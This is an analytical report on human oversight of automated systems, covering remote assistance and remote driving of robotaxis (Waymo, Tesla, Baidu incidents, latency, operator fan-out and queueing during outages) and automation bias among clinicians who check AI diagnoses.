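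Markey's office has asked whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. This seems unlikely, because the robotaxi had already stopped for the bus when it sent the question, and the stop arms were still out when it drove off. A picture half a second old should have shown much the same thing. A more plausible guess is that one of the passing cars blocked the camera's view, or that the agent saw traffic flowing past the bus and concluded that nobody needed to stop.

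Waymo's cars had also had trouble with school buses before. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describes a software defect: cars that had stopped for a bus could set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo finished updating the cars in November 2025. By mid-January, the Austin school district had counted 24 violations, some of them after the update, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

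In November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened afterwards. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and Waymo says it has received no citations since March. As part of the inquiry, NHTSA has to find out what caused the later incidents. If wrong answers from agents caused many of them, an update to the driving software alone would not have been enough.

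### What a yes-or-no question hands over

The prompt in Austin combined the questions of whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" is correct for a delivery truck and for a school bus with its lights off. A hurried agent might also choose "No" because no signals were visible in the picture. The robotaxi would receive the same answer in all three cases, although the third is a reason to keep waiting.

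The prompt also left out what would happen next. It asked the agent to identify something, but the answer worked as permission to drive. Someone who is asked whether it is safe to pass a vehicle will probably look for children. Someone who is asked what kind of vehicle it is may look only at the vehicle. (How such a question should appear on the screen is a problem for interface design.)

A wrong "Yes" makes the robotaxi wait a few more seconds, while a wrong "No" could kill a child. The car should need much stronger evidence to accept a "No", such as a second person's agreement or its own detection of the stop arms folding in.

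How far the car should trust a "No" also depends on what its own sensors have detected. In a hypothetical case, the sensors indicate a 0.9 probability that the signals are active, and the agent answers wrongly 2% of the time, whether the signals are active or off. In 1,000 such scenes, the signals are active in 900, and the agent wrongly answers "No" in 18 of them. The signals are off in the other 100, and the agent correctly answers "No" in 98. Of the 116 "No" answers, 18 are wrong, or about one in six.

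If the sensors had been evenly split, only one "No" in 50 from an equally accurate agent would have been wrong. A car that sets off after every "No", regardless of its own evidence, is treating the answer as a command. The NTSB has not said how confident the Austin car was, or how its software combined the agent's answer with its own evidence.

### Advice that the car can refuse

Waymo says its agents give advice, which the car can use or reject. It told Senator Edward J. Markey that it designed the car to refuse unsafe path suggestions and tests this in every software release. The other companies gave similar assurances. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances.

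The assurance is reasonable for some kinds of advice. If an agent draws a path through a space that a cyclist is about to enter, the car has better information than the agent because its sensors are at the scene and their data is current. The car constantly checks paths for obstacles, and it can reject this one without knowing why the agent chose it.

When a car sends a classification question, such as whether a bus has active signals, it may have little evidence with which to reject a wrong answer. The power to refuse advice therefore protects against errors about things the car can detect, but is much weaker against errors about the thing it needed help to classify. Koopman argues that a useful answer must change what the vehicle does, and this case fits that argument well. Waymo's agent did not steer the car past the bus, but the car would probably have stayed where it was if the agent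 had answered "Yes".

Remote assistance is also of little use in an emergency. On January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran out between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California, into the path of a Waymo car traveling at 17 mph. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car braked by itself, hit her, and stopped almost immediately. She had minor injuries. An agent in Novi then called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. The NTSB describes no action by the agent before the impact, which is consistent with Waymo's statement that it does not rely on agents to avoid collisions.

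In Santa Monica, the car stayed in its lane until the agent directed it to move, whereas in the Cruise crash of 2023 a robotaxi pulled over with a woman trapped beneath it. But Waymo also told Markey that its cars will pull over after detecting a collision whether or not an agent confirms it. A Waymo car that misjudged a collision as Cruise's did would therefore need some safeguard other than the agent to keep it still.

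### What the companies would not disclose

None of the seven companies told Markey how often people intervene. May Mobility said that figures from different companies are not comparable and could mislead. Waymo called the raw number of requests immaterial, because its cars resolve most of them before anyone answers.

Waymo is right that the raw number of requests would overstate how much its cars depend on people. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. Waymo's objection does not apply to that figure, which it withheld as a trade secret. Futurism quotes Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, as saying that companies keep the numbers quiet because they would show "how not-capable these systems really are".

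Motional came closest to an answer, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that its cars have become better at driving round such obstacles, but it does not show that they need less help overall, because the share can fall while the total number of interactions rises.

The companies were somewhat more open about latency, the delay on the link between vehicle and person. The figures below are one-way times from the letters and from later correspondence with Markey's office.

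| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centers | 150 ms (median) | Not given |
| Waymo, Philippine centers | 250 ms (median) | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey's staff treat the extra 100 milliseconds from the Philippines as evidence against Waymo's claim that physical distance matters less than network quality. Distance does add some delay, since light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond and 12,000 km of cable would add about 60 milliseconds each way. But in remote assistance the person causes most of the delay, and another tenth of a second makes little difference when an agent takes five seconds to study a scene.

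A pedestrian walking at a normal pace covers about 7 meters in those five seconds, however fast the link is. A latency limit would do little about this. It might help more if the car discarded any answer based on a picture more than a few seconds old. When Markey's office announced the findings, it said he would introduce a bill with latency standards. Its report on the companies acknowledges that no research has established how much latency would make remote assistance dangerous.

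Vehicles pull over when the link fails, and the staff also see this as an admission that the vehicles depend on timely help in dangerous situations. It could equally be a sign of good design, since a level 4 vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition without help. The service does depend on people, but whether safety does too depends on how well the vehicle can find a safe place to stop.

### Driving through a delay

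Latency matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance, because a remote driver has to react to the road. Suppose an obstacle appears while a remote driver is moving a car at 10 mph, or 4.5 meters per second. The link takes 250 milliseconds each way, and the driver takes a second to react. These values are assumed, since Tesla has not published its latency.

| Stage | Time | Distance covered |
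|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the driver | 0.25 s | 1.1 m |
| The driver sees the obstacle and brakes | 1 s | 4.5 m |
| The command reaches the car | 0.25 s | 1.1 m |
| Total before the brakes act | 1.5 s | 6.7 m |

The car travels 2.2 meters during the link delay alone. Once the brakes act, it needs just over a meter to stop under hard braking, so the obstacle has to be about 8 meters away when it appears. At 30 mph, the car would cover 20 meters before the brakes acted, compared with 1.3 meters at 2 mph. A low speed limit therefore removes much of the danger of a slow link.

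Delay also makes steering harder when there is nothing to avoid. A driver keeps a car straight by constantly making small corrections, and a remote driver makes them on the basis of where the car used to be. Let *x* be the car's distance from its intended line, *τ* the total delay in seconds, and *k* how strongly the driver steers back for each meter of error. A simple model of the car's movement is

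d*x*/d*t* = −*k* × *x*(*t* − *τ*)

The car returns smoothly to its line only if *k* × *τ* is below about 0.37. Above that, it overshoots, because the driver is still correcting an error that no longer exists. Above about 1.57, each swing is wider than the last.

Drivers respond faster when steering continuously than when something surprises them, so suppose a continuously steering driver takes 0.3 seconds to respond. The link adds half a second, which brings the total delay to 0.8 seconds. To avoid overshooting, the driver can then steer back only about three-eighths as strongly as they could without the link delay. Real drivers look ahead and anticipate, so they should do better than this model. A delay that keeps changing is probably worse than a constant one, because the driver cannot learn to allow for it.

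Experimental work on latency includes *Teleoperation: the holy grail to solve problems of automated driving? Sure, but latency matters*, a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. Markey's office cites it as evidence that latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. May Mobility's worst case is well above that figure, and Motional's typical delay from car to person equals it. But neither company lets its staff drive remotely, and the threshold doesn't apply to answering questions. Tesla, whose staff do drive remotely, is one of the two companies that gave Markey no latency figure.

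Signal delay determines what commands a person can usefully send to a distant robot. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so the Soviet crews who drove the Lunokhod rovers from Earth in the 1970s could not see the effect of a command for at least 2.6 seconds. A rover moving at 2 km/h covers about 1.4 meters in that time, which is manageable if the driver goes slowly and stops often. A signal to Mars takes between about 3 and 22 minutes, which makes remote driving impractical. NASA's engineers instead send a Mars rover a list of instructions, and the rover can pick its own way around rocks. Their role is closer to that of a road vehicle's remote assistant than to the remote driving done by the Lunokhod crews.

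Even without any delay, a remote driver gets less information than a person in the car. Playtech's *Cinci accidente Tesla Robotaxi ridică întrebări despre cine conduce*, a Romanian news report, mentions limited camera angles and missing physical sensations as problems in tight spaces. A flat screen also shows both eyes the same image, so the driver loses the difference between the two eyes' views that helps people judge distance at close range. A wide-angle camera shows more of the scene but makes nearby objects look farther away. A driver in the car can also lean forward to see past the windshield pillar, or feel a wheel start to climb a curb.

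### Tesla's collisions under remote control

Tesla told Markey that its staff drive a car only as a last resort, to move it out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. The system also limits acceleration and checks the quality of the connection.

Tesla has to report crashes to NHTSA. The news site Electrek found five collisions under remote control among Tesla's 36 robotaxi reports in the September 2026 data, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

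| When and where | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Tree stump | Not given by UA.News |
| August 2026, Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph |

Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, notes that the Houston report formally classifies the event as a remote operator collision. Both August reports carry a similar label. Playtech explains that the count also includes collisions in which only the description showed that a remote operator was in control. In November, Motorhead (2026) still counted five in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog critical of Tesla.

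A misjudged distance seems a more likely cause of the slowest collisions than delay. At 0.4 mph, a car covers about 9 cm in half a second. That could matter in the gap between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, but an operator who knew how close the SUV was would presumably have stopped sooner. Delay could have played a larger part at 8 or 9 mph, because on the assumptions used above the car would cover between 5 and 6 meters before the brakes acted. The published descriptions do not establish the cause in either case.

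All five cars hit stationary objects. Tesla's letter does not mention any automatic braking for obstacles during remote driving. Any such braking failed to prevent these collisions. If the car cannot brake by itself in that mode, Tesla has removed a safeguard when the driver's view is poorest, much as Uber removed one when it switched off the Volvo's emergency braking.

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate how risky its remote driving is, because the company has not disclosed how often its remote operators take over. Five collisions in 500 takeovers would be a rate of 1%, which would be alarming for such short, slow movements, while five in 50,000 would be 0.01%. Remote operators also take over cars that are already stuck in awkward places, so even a known rate would not be comparable with the rate for ordinary driving.

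A fairer comparison would be with leaving the car where it was until a worker arrived. Clearing an alley quickly may be worth a scraped dumpster. The July 2025 collision is harder to excuse because the car mounted a curb at a speed that could have injured someone standing there.

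## One operator for many machines

A remote assistant who spends half a minute on a request and then returns to a pool can look after many vehicles, which is much of why remote assistance is affordable. The number of vehicles depends on how often they request help, how long each response takes, and whether the requests all arrive at once.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can operate at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine goes on working acceptably after the person turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again. The formula is

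fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a vehicle drives for 20 minutes between requests, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. While one vehicle drives, the assistant has time to help 40 others, so the fan-out is 41.

An assistant with 41 vehicles would be busy every second, and whenever two vehicles needed help at once, one would have to wait. The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to switch scenes, for example from a building site in Phoenix to a double-parked van in San Francisco. If switching adds 15 seconds to each request, the fan-out falls from 41 to 27.

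Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge that interaction takes more effort as the number of machines grows, partly because the operator has more to remember. At some point another robot adds nothing to what the team achieves. They also note that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A high fan-out can therefore be a sign of a slow robot. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, propose a replacement for the models based on neglect time and report that it is more accurate.

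### From robots to drones

Published estimates of fan-out range from a third of a robot (three operators for one machine) to about 16 robots, depending largely on how autonomous the robots are. In a 2007 experiment by Missy Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirected them in flight. Their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance suffers once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

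The figure of 16 is for missiles, so it is of little use to a robotaxi company. The 70% limit may apply better, because it concerns the operator. In the example above, it would cut the fan-out from 41 to about 28, before any allowance for switching. Interventions by remote driving took 161 seconds on average in one set of trials, which would cut the fan-out much further, to about eight.

The US rules for small drones, known as Part 107, forbid a person to pilot more than one drone at a time, but the Federal Aviation Administration can waive this. Companies that stage drone light shows use waivers to let one pilot fly hundreds of aircraft. The drones follow a prewritten program, and the pilot can stop the show by sending them all one command. Delivery drones fly to different addresses and meet different problems, so a light show is poor evidence that one person could handle a hundred of them.

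### Waymo's 43 vehicles per agent

In February 2026, Waymo reported roughly 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. These agents do not watch the vehicles, so no agent has to monitor 43 of them at once.

The ratio of vehicles to agents doesn't show how hard the agents work. Suppose each agent covers 43 vehicles and each help request takes 30 seconds. If each vehicle sends one request an hour, an agent has about 21 minutes of work per hour. If each vehicle sends four, the agent has 86 minutes of work per hour, which is impossible.

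Waymo tracks its request rate by city and time of day to plan staffing, according to its letter to Senator Markey, but keeps the rate secret. The published numbers are also rough because some of the 3,000 vehicles are parked or charging at any moment, and requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

In March 2026, San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo for its ratio of remote operators to vehicles. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo's representatives declined to give it, although the company had published enough figures two weeks earlier for a fair estimate.

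### What happens when requests queue

Suppose 70 agents can each answer any kind of request in 30 seconds. Together they can handle 8,400 requests an hour. If 3,000 vehicles each send one request an hour, almost no vehicle waits.

The Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges, gives the waiting time when demand is higher but still within capacity. Let *N* be the number of agents, *s* the average time per request, and *a* the number of requests that arrive per second multiplied by *s*. On average, *a* agents are busy. Let

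*X* = (*a*<sup>*N*</sup>/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *a*)

and let *S* be the sum of *a*<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*! for every *k* from 0 to *N* − 1. The probability that a new request has to wait is

*P*(wait) = *X*/(*S* + *X*)

and the average wait, counting the requests that do not wait at all, is *P*(wait) × *s*/(*N* − *a*).

| Requests per hour (assumed) | Share of time agents are busy | Requests that wait | Average wait |
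|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 36% | Almost none | Almost zero |
| 7,200 | 86% | 15% | 0.4 s |
| 8,000 | 95% | 59% | 5 s |
| 8,280 | 99% | 86% | 26 s |

Between the second row and the last, demand rises by 15% and the average wait becomes about 60 times as long. A company that cuts staff until everyone is nearly always busy will see little harm until quite late in the cuts, when the harm becomes large.

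If something causes every vehicle to send four requests an hour, the agents receive 12,000 requests an hour but can answer only 8,400, so the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour, or 60 a minute. Erlang C no longer applies, because it works only when *a* is below *N*.

The backlog would not grow at that rate for long, because a car waiting for an answer makes no further requests. Once 900 of the 3,000 cars have stopped, the other 2,100 make 8,400 requests an hour, which is as many as the agents can answer. The queue then levels off, with 30% of the fleet stationary and a wait of about six minutes per request. It would reach most of that length within half an hour.

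Erlang C also assumes that requests arrive independently. This is more or less true when one car meets a fallen branch and another meets a parked van, but not when a single cause affects many cars at once. Planning from ordinary request rates gives no protection against such an event.

### The San Francisco power failure

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment. The checks had worked well enough in smaller outages.

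According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the company detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon, and its cars had little trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo's product director told the supervisors that the cars encountered more dark signals as the outage went on, and so sent more checks to the agents. Nightfall may have contributed, since the sun sets in San Francisco at about 5 p.m. in late December and an unlit intersection is harder to read at night, but Waymo has not mentioned this.

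Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the commission's definition of a stop the car could not end without outside help. SFCTA reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops. Waymo says that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that the cars drove on by themselves after over 96% of them. People had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases, 63 by SFCTA's count. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day without getting stuck.

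The failures mattered more than that proportion suggests. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The outage also overloaded Waymo's hotline for first responders, so the city's emergency staff had trouble reaching the company. The Voice of San Francisco reports that they called the hotline 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

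CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* offers another explanation, that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed. Some may have, but Waymo told both the commission and the supervisors that a surge in requests slowed its responses. Waymo's account is easier to believe because blaming the network would have been more comfortable for the company.

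Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. At the hearing covered by ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Waymo said its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there no longer need to request a check. One decision by a person replaces hundreds or thousands of separate checks, but the cars now cross those intersections without anyone confirming that it is safe. If the checks were catching mistakes, Waymo has given up some safety at each intersection to keep the streets clear. It has not published how often its agents answered "no".

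The change deals with blackouts, but Koopman wants regulators to ask for proof that the companies can also handle an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). An earthquake could cause dark traffic signals, blocked roads and a failing network all at once, and every car could send operators a different request for help.

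### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

On March 31, 2026, at least 100 of the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Some cars stopped on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. One passenger told the journalist Zeyi Yang that it took her 30 minutes to reach customer support.

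Baidu's cars do not seem to have stopped because of a staffing backlog. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that an automated message in one vehicle mentioned a "network issue", and quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought a communication breakdown was the more likely cause. If he is right, extra remote assistants could not have restarted the cars, because nothing they sent would have reached the vehicles. But the delay in reaching support suggests that a fleet-wide fault creates a staffing problem even when understaffing did not cause the fault.

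SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that crowds and unexpected road closures trapped around a dozen Waymo cars after a fireworks display in San Francisco on July 4, 2026. Some were stuck so long that their batteries ran out. Remote agents had no clear path to suggest, and people who could go to the cars were scarce. Waymo sent out its roadside crew, and tow trucks later removed other cars. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the city's mayor then asked for statewide standards for robotaxis in major events and emergencies.

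### Keeping the queue safe

**Priority queues.** Waymo told the supervisors that it had created a kind of triage for operational problems. Triage helps the cars that most need an answer, such as one blocking a fire engine, but it does not add capacity. In the overloaded example, suppose one request in ten comes from a car in a dangerous position. Those 1,200 requests an hour would occupy about ten agents and could get answers almost at once. The other cars would wait longer, and the number of stationary cars would stay at about 900. To set priorities, the company also has to know which cars are in the way, which is hard if the fire department cannot get through on the phone.

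**Reserve staff.** Answering 12,000 requests an hour with an average wait of about 3 seconds would take roughly 105 agents, 50% more than the 70 in the example. The extra agents would have to start within minutes, since most of the queue forms in the first half hour. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the San Francisco hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to expand its workforce in emergencies, and Cummings has called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations. Results from simulations of robot teams also support keeping spare capacity rather than having operators work near their limit. But a reserve large enough for an earthquake would sit idle nearly all the time. Training other employees to answer the simplest requests would be cheaper than keeping a second shift on call.

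A company can also reduce the number of requests its remote staff receive by running fewer cars. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will offer fewer robotaxis if necessary. Before heavy rain on November 18, 2026, Waymo reduced its Bay Area fleet, then paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Floods still disabled one car and left another blocking an intersection. This was a much better result than in December, though Waymo had more warning of the storm than of the substation fire.

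**Cars that can wait safely.** These measures all try to get the car an answer sooner, but a more robust solution is a car that does no harm while it waits. The 900 stationary cars in the example could block a city if they stopped in traffic lanes, whereas a six-minute wait at the curb would only be a nuisance to passengers. Aurora says its trucks can already wait safely.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a system qualifies as level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for remote assistance, or reaches a minimal risk condition. He has also pressed SAE International to set minimum requirements for that condition, so that a company could not apply the term to any stop. For example, a car stopped in the middle of a dark intersection is stable but arguably has not minimized risk.

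Pulling over takes space, however, and the cars trapped on July 4 had none. A car that may need to wait has to start searching for a place to stop before traffic closes around it, even though it might resolve the uncertainty by itself a few seconds later.

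## Clinicians checking machine-learning diagnoses

Clinicians who check a program's diagnosis often cannot tell whether it is right, even afterwards. A safety driver who misses an error usually finds out within seconds, but a radiologist who accepts a wrong "normal" may find out a year later, when the patient returns with a tumor, or never. The radiologist therefore has little chance to learn which cases the program gets wrong. Outside emergencies, clinicians seldom fail because they run out of time. A mammogram can usually wait until a radiologist is ready to read it, whereas a robotaxi that waits for an answer can block a street.

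Researchers face the same problem when they score an experiment. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, note that most chest conditions have no definitive test, and that where one exists, which patients get it depends on the radiologist's recommendation. They therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists to assess each patient, and scored everyone else against the panel's average. "Accuracy" in such a study means agreement with experts, so a radiologist who noticed something the panel had missed would get a lower score.

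### When the advice arrives and how it misleads

Some programs show their result before the clinician examines the case. Others give it during the examination. The voice system in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for example, made suggestions while doctors were still gathering information from the patient. A program can also withhold its result until the clinician has recorded an opinion, which the clinician may then revise. Early advice can draw attention to something the clinician would have missed, but it may also lead the clinician to decide before looking properly. Late advice at least leaves a record of the clinician's unaided opinion.

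*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two kinds of error that automation bias can produce. An error of commission is following wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no prompt, as when a radiologist overlooks a lump that the software did not mark.

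Clinicians can also ignore correct advice, which is called under-reliance. Teaching doctors to distrust the software may reduce errors of commission but increase under-reliance, so a study must count both to show whether the doctors have become better at using it. Errors of commission are the easiest to study, because an experimenter can plant a wrong answer and count how many clinicians repeat it.

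### Trials with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on large language models (programs such as ChatGPT that generate text), including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

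Graders who did not know which group each physician was in gave the first group an average score of 84.9% and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 8 to 20. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the difference on the cases with errors was closer to 28 points. Some physicians may never have seen the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

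No group in this trial worked without ChatGPT. Part of the gap comes from the second group not getting good advice, so the trial does not show that flawed advice is worse than none. Other work suggests that it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were with no advice. Warnings may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even though they had been told the system was unreliable.

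In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built and tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites the guidelines, textbooks and case reports it has retrieved. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions unaided. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, rated whether its sources supported it, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

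Physicians were much more likely to change their answer when a citation seemed to support CORA's. In the 48 instances where a physician was right and CORA was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 where they saw no support for CORA in the citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one citation seemed to support it. This tendency helped when CORA was right. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer then adopted CORA's 77% of the time if a citation seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did.

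The physicians' reliance on the citations was reasonable. When most raters saw support in a citation, CORA was right on 93% of questions, compared with 66% otherwise, so the cue was usually reliable. However, the evidence on when it fails comes from a small number of cases, and the physicians judged the citations themselves. Someone who is already wavering may be more likely to see support in a source, in which case the rating is partly a result of persuasion as well as a cause.

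Wrong advice did much less damage in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where pathologists read cases with and without AI. Accuracy fell after the AI's advice in 32 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of these met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Because the model was wrong in only 120 observations, the more useful figure is the rate of harm when it was wrong, which was one in ten. The physicians did far worse with CORA's apparently well-sourced mistakes. The pathologists may have done better partly because they could check a prediction against the tissue on the slide.

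Evidence from working clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial in which a classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. But the notes would also be hard to tell apart if physicians had hardly used that content, so the result doesn't show that they checked it well.

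### What experience protects against

In the best-known experiment on radiologists, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories of suspicion on the standard BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

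| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, more experienced readers did much better, but even the most experienced got over half of the mammograms wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, points out that the AI was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. The table also doesn't show how the same readers would have done without a suggestion.

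A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. That share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and did not change among very experienced readers. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, so a larger study might find some effect on very experienced readers too.

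A wrong suggestion can also do harm by making a clinician more confident in a wrong answer without changing it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked residents why they had revised their readings after seeing an AI's output. Those who changed the category gave various reasons, including having overlooked a finding. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. The paper suggests that the AI may have reassured these residents without prompting them to look at the image again.

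### Ignoring a better reader

In an experiment first circulated in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues found almost the reverse of automation bias. They hired 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with an AI's predicted probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy did improve when they saw the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

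The radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions, but not far enough. This cannot be the whole explanation, because even a hint that someone underrates should do a little good, and some of the radiologists' assessments got worse. Agarwal and colleagues explain the harm by a second mistake, which is easiest to see in their model of how a radiologist combines two opinions:

log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

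An ideal reasoner would weight the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own (*d*) equally, with *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own (*b* < *d*). They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, whereas an ideal reasoner would count only what the AI adds to the evidence already considered.

In a hypothetical example, a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the odds of pneumonia at 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI also flags pneumonia. If its result were independent of the radiologist's judgment and multiplied the odds by four, they would rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But the AI is responding to the same shadow, so its result might justify multiplying the odds by only 1.5, which gives 6 to 1, or 86%. A radiologist who settled on 94% would be counting the shadow twice.

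In the experiment, the AI's predictions helped when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, but did harm when the AI was uncertain or the radiologist was confident. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment better. Their AI was an academic program from 2019, and a stronger one would presumably shift more cases to the AI.

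The same physician can trust a machine too much in one case and too little in another on the same afternoon, so these experiments do not show that clinicians in general do one or the other. A hospital needs to know the combined effect of the two faults.

### The accuracy of clinician and model together

Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *g* the probability that the clinician's final answer is right when the model is right, and *w* the probability that it is right when the model is wrong. The accuracy of the two together is

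*a* × *g* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

In a hypothetical example, a model is right in 90% of cases, and the clinician checking it reaches the right answer in 97% of those. If the clinician also reaches the right answer in 45% of the cases the model gets wrong, about the figure for Dratsch's very experienced readers, overall accuracy is 87.3% + 4.5% = 91.8%, slightly better than the model alone. If that share is 20%, as with the inexperienced readers, overall accuracy is 89.3%, slightly worse.

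The clinician improves on the model only if the errors caught outnumber the right answers spoiled:

(1 − *a*) × *w* > *a* × (1 − *g*)

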